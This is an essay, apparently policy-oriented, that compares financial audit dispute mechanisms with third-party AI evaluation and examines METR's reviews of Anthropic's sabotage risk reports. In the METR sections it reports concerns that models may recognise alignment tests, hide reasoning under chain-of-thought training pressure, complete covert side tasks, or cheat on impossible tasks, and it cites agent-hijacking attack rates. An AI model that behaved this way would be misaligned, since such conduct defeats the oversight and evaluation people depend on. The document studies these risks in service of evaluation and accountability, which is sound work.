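Suppose a manufacturer values its patents at $100 million, but its auditor concludes that the evidence supports at most $60 million. The company has reported a pre-tax profit of $200 million, so lowering the value to $60 million would reduce that profit by a fifth.

The auditor and the company's managers would start by comparing their evidence. The managers may have a new licensing deal that the auditor hasn't seen, and if it justifies the higher value, the dispute ends. The PCAOB's *AS 1301*, the standard on what auditors must tell a company's directors, doesn't count this as a disagreement, because the auditor was working from incomplete facts.

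The auditor also doesn't have to agree with the company's exact figure. A patent's value depends on future sales, so the auditor checks whether the company's estimate falls within a reasonable range. If the evidence supported anything from $50 million to $105 million, the auditor could accept $100 million. But it would have to tell the directors if the company's estimates were each reasonable but together suggested that managers were biased.

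If the two sides still disagree, the partner in charge of the audit will probably consult specialists elsewhere in the audit firm. These specialists have no working relationship with the client's managers to protect, and they may tell the partner that the client is right. A reviewer from outside the audit team must approve the opinion before the firm issues it.

The dispute then goes to the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's accounts. US law makes this committee responsible for hiring the auditor and resolving the auditor's disagreements with managers. The auditor must give the committee a draft of its report and a list of the errors that managers haven't corrected. The auditor must also report any disagreement that could be significant, even one the two sides have resolved, and any significant difficulty in doing the audit, such as managers withholding information.

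The audit committee isn't neutral, since its members are directors of the company, like those of the board committee that hears Transluce's disagreements with OpenAI. It can order managers to lower the value of the patents, but it can't order the auditor to accept $100 million. It can only replace the auditor, which has its own consequences.

The law firm Perkins Coie advises companies that SEC staff may explain a rule but are "highly unlikely to referee disputes", and that what a company tells the staff may not stay confidential.

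This process depends on auditors telling committees what they are supposed to, because a committee can't resolve a dispute it hasn't heard about. Auditors often fail to do this. The PCAOB's *Audit Committee Communications* reports that its staff continue to find a large number of deficiencies in these communications, though many of them may have nothing to do with disagreements.

### When the company keeps its figure

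If the company refuses to change the value, the auditor has to issue a modified opinion, a formal statement that it can't fully endorse the accounts. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, written by the international body that sets auditing standards, bases the type of opinion on whether the auditor finds the accounts wrong or lacks the evidence to tell, and on whether it judges the problem "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it affects more than a few specific items, if the few items it affects make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts.

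All of this applies only if the problem is material, meaning important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. The table shows how the tests apply to variations on the patents dispute.

| What the auditor concludes | Example | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Any error is immaterial | The patents are overvalued by $400,000 | Unmodified, or "clean" |
| The accounts contain a material error that isn't pervasive | The patents are overvalued by $40 million, but the company has $2 billion of other assets | Qualified: the accounts are fair except for the patents |
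| The accounts contain a material and pervasive error | The patents are overvalued by $40 million and are almost all the company owns | Adverse: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor lacks evidence, and a possible error could be material but not pervasive | The company can't produce the sales forecasts behind the patents' value | Qualified: the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of this gap |
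| The auditor lacks evidence, and a possible error could be material and pervasive | The company has lost most of its financial records | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

The PCAOB's *AS 3105* defines the same three modified opinions for US audits. The two standards differ somewhat when the company restricts the auditor's work. Under *AS 3105*, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the restriction is significant. Under the international standard, the auditor first asks managers to lift the restriction, then tells the directors and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If these steps fail and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit or, if it can't, disclaim an opinion.

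Both standards also limit how far an auditor can soften bad news. In the US, a qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak. An auditor that believes the accounts are materially wrong can't avoid an adverse opinion by issuing a disclaimer. It also can't offset an adverse opinion or a disclaimer by approving individual parts of the accounts. Under the international standard, the auditor must state the size of the error where practicable, so investors would see the $40 million.

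In the US, however, they would probably never see such an opinion. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts with a disclaimer, an adverse opinion or a qualified opinion don't meet the SEC's requirements unless the staff grant a waiver, which is rare. The SEC treats the company as having missed its filing deadline, which can stop the company from using a simpler procedure to sell shares. Thomson Reuters' *Down for the Account* (2015), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, warns that a late filing can also breach stock exchange rules and put the company in default on its debts.

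The manufacturer therefore has strong reasons to accept $60 million, persuade the auditor, or find another auditor. This gives the auditor far more power than a right to publish criticism would. But the auditor knows that refusing a clean opinion could put its client in default, which may make the auditor easier to persuade. If the two sides settle on $75 million, investors see only that figure and a clean opinion. GAO prints its exchanges with agencies, so its readers learn much more about a disagreement than investors do.

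Many larger US companies must also get the auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in their accounts. If the auditor found the $40 million error and the company's controls would have missed it, this is a sign of a material weakness. An auditor that finds a material weakness must give an adverse opinion on the controls, and can't call them "sufficiently effective" or effective with exceptions. The SEC accepts this adverse opinion, so investors could still learn that the controls had failed even after the company had corrected the value.

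### What happens when a company changes auditor

A company that replaces its auditor must tell the public within four business days by filing Form 8-K with the SEC. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* points out that the company can't wait until its annual report to disclose the change, even if the report is due within days.

Item 4.01 of the form and Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K require the company to state whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, and whether the auditor had modified an opinion in the past two years. The company must also describe any disagreement since the start of that period that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides hadn't resolved it. The manufacturer would therefore have to disclose the patents dispute even if it had accepted $60 million before dismissing the auditor.

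The company must show the notice to its former auditor and ask the auditor to tell the SEC by letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Perkins Coie explains that the company must file this letter within two days of receiving it and no more than ten business days after the notice. If the auditor refuses to write one, the company must disclose the refusal.

The rules also make it harder to choose a new auditor for its views on the dispute. If the manufacturer had already asked the new auditor about the patents, it would have to disclose the question, the new auditor's view and whether it had also consulted the old auditor. Before accepting the job, the new auditor must ask its predecessor about disagreements with managers.

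These rules leave gaps. Thomson Reuters notes that a company doesn't have to give its reasons for changing auditor, and many don't. A disagreement counts only if it is between the people responsible for the accounts and those responsible for the audit report. Companies typically show the former auditor a draft of the notice for approval, so the two may agree on cautious wording. Companies rarely disclose disagreements in these notices. That could mean most changes have nothing to do with a dispute, or that companies and auditors avoid calling their disputes disagreements.

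The server maker Super Micro Computer had a much more public dispute. In October 2024, the accounting firm EY resigned during its first audit of the company, saying it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it. Super Micro reported this in a Form 8-K, and its share price fell by about a third in a day. The company disagreed with EY's decision, and a special committee of its board later found no evidence of misconduct by managers. In February 2025, a new auditor, BDO, gave a clean opinion on the accounts but an adverse opinion on internal controls.

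BDO's opinions don't show that either side was entirely right, since a company can produce correct accounts with poor controls. Because of the disclosure rules, investors learned of the dispute within days, but they had to wait about four months for another auditor's opinion.

### Whether companies shop for agreeable auditors

Opinion shopping means choosing an auditor because it is likely to give the opinion the company wants. In a 1982 study of US companies, Chee Chow and Steven Rice found that those with qualified opinions were more likely to change auditors. But those that changed were no more likely to get a clean opinion the following year than those that stayed, which suggested that shopping didn't work.

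Clive Lennox argued in 2000 that such comparisons can miss successful shopping, because a company can also shop by keeping an auditor. Suppose one company keeps a lenient auditor while another leaves a strict auditor for a more lenient one. Both have chosen leniency, but comparing them may show no difference. Using data on British companies, Lennox estimated what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite choice about keeping or changing its auditor. He found that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, and concluded that they did shop successfully. This evidence is indirect, because it depends on predicting opinions that no auditor issued.

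In 2016, Nathan Newton and colleagues applied a similar method to US audit opinions on internal controls. They also found signs of successful opinion shopping, mainly where many audit firms competed for clients. The disclosure rules may not have solved the problem, since a company that keeps a lenient auditor has nothing to disclose.

The finding about competition matters for AI because more evaluators would ease the shortage of qualified people but also give each developer more chances to find an agreeable one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Such terms, like the AEF-1 standard, would make it harder to pick the evaluator that asks for the least, but they wouldn't stop a developer from choosing one that interprets evidence more generously.

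### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

An auditor can also be wrong when it agrees with its client. If it accepts the $100 million without checking the sales forecasts, neither side has any reason to complain. The PCAOB looks for such failures by inspecting a selection of each firm's audits. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't decide what the patents are worth.

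The audit firm can respond to a draft of the inspection report, normally within 30 days. The PCAOB may revise the draft, and it attaches the firm's response to the final report, leaving out anything confidential. The published part describes failings in individual audits. Strategic Finance's *PCAOB considers naming clients in audit inspection reports* noted in 2020 that these reports didn't name the audited companies. A PCAOB board member argued for naming them because a poor audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

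The PCAOB can publish criticisms of the firm's overall quality controls, such as its training or supervision, only if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix a problem even if it disputes the criticism, but the public may never learn about serious problems that the firm has fixed.

A firm that objected to the draft can ask the SEC to review the final assessment. It can also ask for a review if the PCAOB decides the firm hasn't fixed its quality controls. The firm has 30 days to make either request, and it can't appeal the SEC's decision in court.

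Deloitte's case shows how slow this process can be. In May 2008, the PCAOB sent the firm a report that criticised its quality controls. Deloitte objected that reasonable professionals could reach different judgements about how much audit work was necessary. The PCAOB published the private criticisms in October 2011 because it had concluded that Deloitte hadn't dealt with some of them satisfactorily within the 12 months allowed.

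A company and its auditor can evidently agree on accounts that the auditor hasn't checked properly. The PCAOB's staff reported that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Inspection findings also affect which auditors companies hire. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Shares Insights From Chats With Audit Committee Chairs*, committee chairs said the findings were particularly important when they were considering changing audit firms. This gives firms a commercial reason to do careful work, which partly offsets the temptation to please the client.

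In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the proposal didn't pass the Senate. The PCAOB is still operating in late 2026 under new leadership. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has set out plans to revamp inspections and a new quality control standard, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported a proposal to drop some requirements adopted in 2024, including one for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

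The PCAOB's latest reports on the six largest firms also showed improvement (*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, Cohn, 2026), and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) described progress across a broad range of firms inspected in 2025. Because the PCAOB both chooses and judges the audits, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change comes from better audits and how much from different inspections. In November, the PCAOB created five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (*PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, Bramwell, 2026).

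### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company hires and pays an independent auditor, which checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining to users why it removed their posts. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

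Under Article 37, the platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It must publish this report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit. Platforms published the first round in late 2024.

Suppose an auditor finds that a platform takes three weeks to answer complaints about removed posts, and recommends doubling the number of moderators. The platform might reply that most of the delay comes from faulty software, which it is replacing. Readers can then check the next year's audit to see whether the delay has shrunk.

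No one has to rule on the platform's reasons, but the European Commission can investigate and isn't bound by the auditor's opinion. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, so publishing weak reasons is risky.

The DSA also handles redactions sensibly. A platform can remove confidential information and details that could create security problems from the public version, but it must send the complete version to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for the cuts. At least two public authorities can then check whether the removed passages were secret or only embarrassing.

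DSA auditors can measure how long a platform takes to answer complaints, but they must also judge whether it has taken reasonable and effective measures against broad risks, such as harm to public health. They have no detailed standards for that judgment comparable to accounting rules, a problem also familiar from AI. An auditor and a platform may therefore disagree about what the Act requires as well as what the platform did, and a written reply can't settle such a disagreement.

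### What AI evaluators could adopt

AI evaluators could adopt the categories of modified opinion without waiting for new laws. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to steal confidential data. If the evaluator found a gap in the monitoring of one product, it could give a qualified opinion. If the monitoring failed almost everywhere, it would give an adverse opinion. If the developer refused to provide the logs, the evaluator could disclaim an opinion. Readers could then tell whether the evaluator had found a problem or had been unable to check.

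To use these categories consistently, the auditor and developer would need to agree on what counts as a material problem before testing. They could, for example, count a problem as material if it could change whether the developer's own policy allows the model's release.

The rules on changing auditors would also be useful for AI evaluations. An evaluation contract could require a public notice within four business days if either side ended the work early. The developer would have to describe any disagreement, and the evaluator could publish a letter saying whether it agreed with that description. If the developer then hired another evaluator, it would have to disclose whether it had asked for that evaluator's view of the disputed finding before hiring it.

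Developers could adopt the DSA's duty to give reasons for each recommendation they reject. Disputes over redactions would also be easier to check if developers had to send a regulator the unredacted report with reasons for each cut. The PCAOB's 12 months of privacy would be much too long for a finding about a model. A month or two might suit some criticisms of a company's internal practices, as long as the problem didn't put the public at risk in the meantime.

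Other parts of the system depend on agreed standards, which AI auditing still lacks. The manufacturer and its auditor disagree about future sales, but they accept the same rules for calculating the patents' value from those sales.

Financial auditors also get much of their power from the law. A listed company can replace its auditor but must have one, and the SEC won't accept its accounts without a suitable opinion. Most AI developers can stop working with an evaluator. Illinois will change this for large developers there by requiring annual audits from 2028, but that is weaker than requiring them to get a clean opinion.

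Lawmakers could go further and prohibit developers from releasing a model without a clean opinion. This would give evaluators more power, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to shop for lenient evaluators and to settle disagreements in private, as companies do with their financial auditors. While the science is this unsettled, a regulator would probably do better to accept qualified opinions and require the developer to publish its reply to each one.

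## What changed when Anthropic answered METR's reviews

When a developer answers a critical draft, it may correct the evaluator's mistakes, fix its own, or talk the evaluator out of a sound criticism. Readers who see only the final text can't tell which happened. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence than most because METR dated the steps of each exchange, graded its objections by severity, and twice published two versions of a review so that readers could see what Anthropic's answers had changed.

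The first exchange was a pilot. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the published issues were new, so METR dropped more of its original issues than these totals suggest.

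One of METR's questions led to a correction that made the report less reassuring. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, several about whether training had affected how openly the model reasoned. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out its worst reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

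Anthropic's report team largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern. The team believed that more discussion and time could have resolved some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting for consensus. More time might not have resolved the hardest disagreement, which was over whether Anthropic could rule out that the model recognised its alignment tests. METR doubted that it could, and four months later METR had the same doubt about a newer model.

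### The Opus 4.6 exchange, step by step

The newer model was Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how Anthropic and METR handled the sabotage report for it.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic publishes the report with five passages redacted |
| 11 February | A small METR team receives the unredacted text and can question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel |
| From 11 February | METR asks for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points |
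| 25 February | METR sends Anthropic a draft review |
| 3 March | Anthropic sends METR a revised report |
| 4 March | METR submits two reviews, one of each version of the report, for Anthropic's publication review |
| 12 March | METR publishes both reviews |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the publication date of Anthropic's report in its list of changes. Anthropic had released the model before publishing the report, so METR's review could improve the company's argument but not influence the release.

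METR sorted its objections into two topics. "Analytical rigor" covered whether Anthropic's reasoning supported a claim, and "adequacy of information" covered whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and could easily have gathered more.

METR also gave each objection one of three grades. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably does affect it. METR found no critical issues in the Opus 4.6 report. Given these definitions, a reader who sees eight significant issues would be wrong to assume that METR rejected the company's conclusion.

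METR withdrew some objections after Anthropic sent it information that wasn't in the risk report. It marked the entries for these objections "Issue resolved by private correspondence" instead of deleting them, so readers could see that the public report still lacked that information.

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one of the revised text. When METR finished, the public could read only the original report, so the first version warned readers about flaws that were still in it. The second gave Anthropic credit for its corrections. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report later to resemble the revised one.

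### What the revision removed and what it left

METR's original review listed eight significant issues, 15 minor ones and three that private correspondence had resolved. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two of the significant issues, six of the minor ones and one of the resolved ones.

Both significant issues were about reasoning. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR objected that such goals could plausibly come from other stages of training. METR had also wanted Anthropic to say what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. The minor issues included two sentences for which Anthropic had given no reasons, one of which said that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with a large amount of clean data.

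METR listed every issue it removed but didn't explain how Anthropic had fixed each one. Anthropic could have answered the complaint about poisoned data by adding an argument for its claim or by deleting the claim. Either would have been a correction, but only an argument would have given readers a reason to believe the claim.

The revision had little effect on METR's overall judgement, changing its rating of only one claim out of 15. METR had "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, and it now agreed fully. It kept its two main objections, which were its doubts about the alignment tests and the lack of evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own.

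Anthropic would have needed new experiments to answer either objection, and it sent the revised report six days after receiving METR's draft. Most of the issues that disappeared could be fixed by careful rewriting. This looks more like correction than softening, because a company trying to talk its reviewer out of criticism would probably have started with the main objections.

One change of wording is harder to interpret. In its original review, METR wrote that Opus 4.6 differed enough from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's behaviour couldn't provide strong assurance about the newer one. In the second, METR called the differences only "plausibly" large enough, and it no longer asked Anthropic to support its claim with experiments. METR said it had edited a few issues where part of a disagreement was resolved, but it didn't list the edits. Anthropic may have made a good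 argument, or METR may have decided that it had been too confident. METR published both texts, so readers can see the change.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 came mainly from a survey of 16 of its employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. According to the sabotage report, none of them believed it could.

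The count of "0 of 16" came after Anthropic had followed up with five of the employees. According to the system card, three of them had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. METR wrote in March that all five changed their answers to no after Anthropic contacted them. It said that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result and that the five might have felt pressured by being contacted, but it graded the issue as minor. Anthropic kept the sentence in its revised report, and METR's second review still included the objection.

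Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for the changed answers. It said the employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. People misread survey questions, and asking again can correct mistakes. But Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, no one would have found out. It would have been fairer to ask all 16 again, or to have someone outside the company do it.

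METR discussed the survey again in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. That section of Anthropic's report covered a different danger, that AI might automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence here too, because most of its other tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative.

This time METR had the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but noted that it had seen only summaries. The missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no" came from one of these five, whose original response, according to Anthropic, "was clearly answering something different". METR's March statement that all five had changed their answers was therefore also wrong. In fact, 15 employees put the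 chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

The 50% cutoff is a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest option in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every employee had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, though 40% is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

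METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, though it considered this a minor issue. The survey's title referred to the safety level that the survey was meant to help rule out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

### A right conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

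METR relied on evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. That was a sensible way to judge the risk in May, but much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's agreement with the conclusion doesn't mean that Anthropic had good enough evidence at the time.

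The exchange behind the May review took longer than the one in February. It began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and its two versions on 27 April. The second version was based only on changes METR expected, whereas in March METR had read the revised text.

METR removed two issues from the updated version, expecting Anthropic to say that one employee had never directly answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The survey had used that word, but the report had left it out. The omission made the result sound stronger, because a model that needs more than modest improvements could still be only three months away from replacing a researcher.

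Anthropic could make both corrections in a few minutes. Neither would resolve METR's objections to the survey's design, because Anthropic had already run the survey. METR also kept its objection that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example if humans still chose the direction and AI did everything else.

The table compares the number of issues in each exchange. For the pilot, the first figure comes from an earlier draft of METR's review, and for the others it comes from the original published version.

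| Anthropic's report | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Section on automated research, February 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so the shorter lists don't reflect a change of mind about the risk. The totals are also a poor measure of how much a report improved, because a missing word and a survey that can't distinguish 1% from 49% each count as one issue.

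### When private information closes an issue

The three issues that METR marked as resolved in its original Opus 4.6 review differ in how much a reader can check.

One issue concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic had said it didn't trust the result because the test hadn't brought out the model's full ability, but it hadn't reported what the result was. It told METR privately that the model had performed poorly, and then added information to the revised report. METR removed the issue altogether. This is the best outcome, provided the revised text becomes public.

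METR had also asked whether the model reasoned openly about cheating when it faced impossible tasks. Anthropic answered that the model generally did, and METR included this answer in its review. Readers therefore know what Anthropic claims, but not how many transcripts Anthropic looked at or how often the model failed to mention its cheating.

The remaining issue was that Opus 4.6 refused requests for help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR wanted to know why before treating this as evidence of good alignment. Anthropic sent some information about the cause, and METR was satisfied. But METR didn't say what the cause was, so readers can verify only that it withdrew the objection.

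METR may have been right to withdraw all three. But Anthropic's first answer about chain-of-thought training in the pilot and its count of the survey responses were both wrong, and both mistakes came to light in later correspondence with METR. A short private answer that no one follows up could contain a similar mistake.

Anthropic's private answers didn't always help its case. Its sabotage report included results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more likely to suspect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

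METR could make private answers easier to judge by always stating whether it had received an assurance, a summary or the underlying data. It has sometimes done this. In the pilot, it reported that it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good and wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything confidential.

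Passages that Anthropic redacts from a report get more scrutiny than information it never includes. METR read all five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much, although it thought part of one passage could be released. Anthropic also made the redacted text available to its technical employees, who could notice if a cut was misleading. But Anthropic shared other information with METR only in correspondence, and METR didn't review whether it belonged in the report. A company could therefore avoid justifying a redaction by leaving a fact out of its report and sending it to the evaluator in a message.

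In the pilot, METR thought that some redacted information about differences between models was important to its conclusions, and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. Anthropic then described in its final report what it had shared with METR and gave some details. An evaluator could take the same approach to private correspondence by listing the facts its conclusions depend on and asking the developer to publish each one or explain why it can't.

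### The veto and the single rephrasing

Anthropic had the right to veto both the March and May reviews. METR explained that the two organisations were still piloting the process, and that Anthropic's editorial control was mainly meant for removing sensitive information. METR could also tell readers if Anthropic had redacted anything.

The publication review in March led to one change, in which METR rephrased a minor issue to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted information. The rephrased issue appears to be the same one in which METR's wording became more tentative, so readers can't easily separate the effect of confidentiality from that of Anthropic's arguments. In May, Anthropic redacted nothing.

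Anthropic had a veto, but it let METR publish the statement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. That criticism is more damaging than any in the reviews that OpenAI approved. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout both reviews, that they were under way, so it couldn't easily have blocked one without anyone noticing.

METR wanted later agreements to limit publication review to redactions. Anthropic still had a veto over the work of Jurkovic and colleagues in October 2026, because it had engaged them before announcing new terms that month. Under those terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still redact non-public information, and it redacted METR's October assessment of AI research at the company extensively. Anthropic gave up the power to stop a review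 just as METR began to rely more on evidence that readers can't see.

### What Anthropic published afterwards

It's unclear whether Anthropic published the revised text of either February report. Without that text, readers can't confirm that Anthropic made the corrections for which METR removed issues, so they should rely on the original reviews, as METR advised.

Anthropic may have saved some corrections for its next report, since it planned to publish one every three to six months. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists two of METR's main concerns among its limitations: that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that they may have stronger covert abilities. It also updates the threshold for automated AI research and adds sections on redactions and on how Anthropic reviews its risk reports. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes,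 but Anthropic's own staff had also raised doubts in an internal review of the pilot.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed two sections anyway and published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. The report described the situation as of 15 July, so METR's comments came more than three months later, too late to affect many decisions about the models it covered.

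Comments that arrive this late are useful mainly if they improve the next report. METR could make this easier for readers to check by keeping a numbered list of open issues and carrying it over from one review to the next. Each entry could state whether Anthropic had published new evidence, withdrawn the claim, answered in private or done nothing.

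## When the dispute is about how the test was run

METR's reviews were mostly about Anthropic's reasoning, and Anthropic could answer many of the objections by rewriting a paragraph. When an evaluator reports the result of its own test, the developer may object that the evaluator ran the test badly. Repeating the test can settle that dispute only if both sides know which conditions differed the first time, and many evaluators don't keep enough records for that.

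### Why one model gets different scores

A company may test an early version of a model in December and release a different version in April under the same name. It can also change the software around a model without announcing it. CyberScoop described a two-round study of election information. Google AI wrote summaries in the first round, but in the second it gave only links when researchers asked about elections in incognito mode.

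Results can also depend on the interface used to reach the model. A consumer chatbot comes with the company's system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and often with web search, while API customers have to add these themselves. The connection can also fail during a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that when the research group tested the model Grok 4 in July 2025 on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard original maths problems, timeouts and network errors interrupted eight of 48 problems. Epoch generally had to mark these as wrong.

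The harness and its tools can determine whether a model finishes a long task. OpenAI reports in its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important information as a long session fills up. The computing budget can matter as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on similar tasks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit.

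Two graders can score identical transcripts differently. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 depended on how METR scored cheating. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six once human reviewers had disqualified successes achieved by cheating. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Under the published method, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and about 27% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented method, the rates were 32% and 20%, which reversed the two models' ranking. Claude 3.5 was the safest of the three under both methods.

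Developers' own tables can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That explains why some figures differed from the draft it had sent to journalists, but not why others changed after publication.

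### What an evaluator should disclose

OpenAI's playbook bases the test setup on what the evaluator wants to claim. To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would plausibly have. To compare several models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them. To test a safeguard, the evaluator should match the resources of the attacker they have in mind, because too small a budget can miss a successful attack and too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

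Many arguments about method start when someone uses a test suited to one kind of claim to support a different kind. Suppose an evaluator runs four companies' models in the same simple harness and none of them completes a task. The evaluator can report that all four failed under those conditions, but can't conclude that none of them is capable of the task. OpenAI wants evaluators to call a result a lower bound if scores are still rising when the budget runs out.

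The table lists what OpenAI thinks an evaluator should disclose, with entries from an invented test of voting information.

| What to disclose | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| The claim | We estimate how often the chatbot gives a wrong deadline. We don't compare it with other chatbots. |
| The content of the test | 200 questions about registration in ten states, five of them printed in full |
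| The system tested | Exact version, consumer website, free account, web search on, the company's filters on |
| The budget | One attempt per question, with a limit of two minutes |
| How the evaluator drew out the result | Questions typed as voters phrase them, with no follow-up |
| Checks on validity | Two people compared every answer with the state's website. They excluded three questions because the official pages contradicted each other. |

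This list would help both evaluators and developers, and it takes little effort to compile if the evaluator keeps notes during the test. OpenAI hopes the list will contribute to formal standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in founding the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for assessing AI systems.

The playbook reflects OpenAI's position as a developer. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This suits an evaluator who wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do, but one comparing several companies would have to let each of them nominate a harness, or choose one that none of them makes. OpenAI also makes disclosure subject to "security or confidentiality concerns", which a developer could cite to keep the harness secret. The playbook does not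 settle how to test a model's tendency to misbehave, where a stronger harness may change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe.

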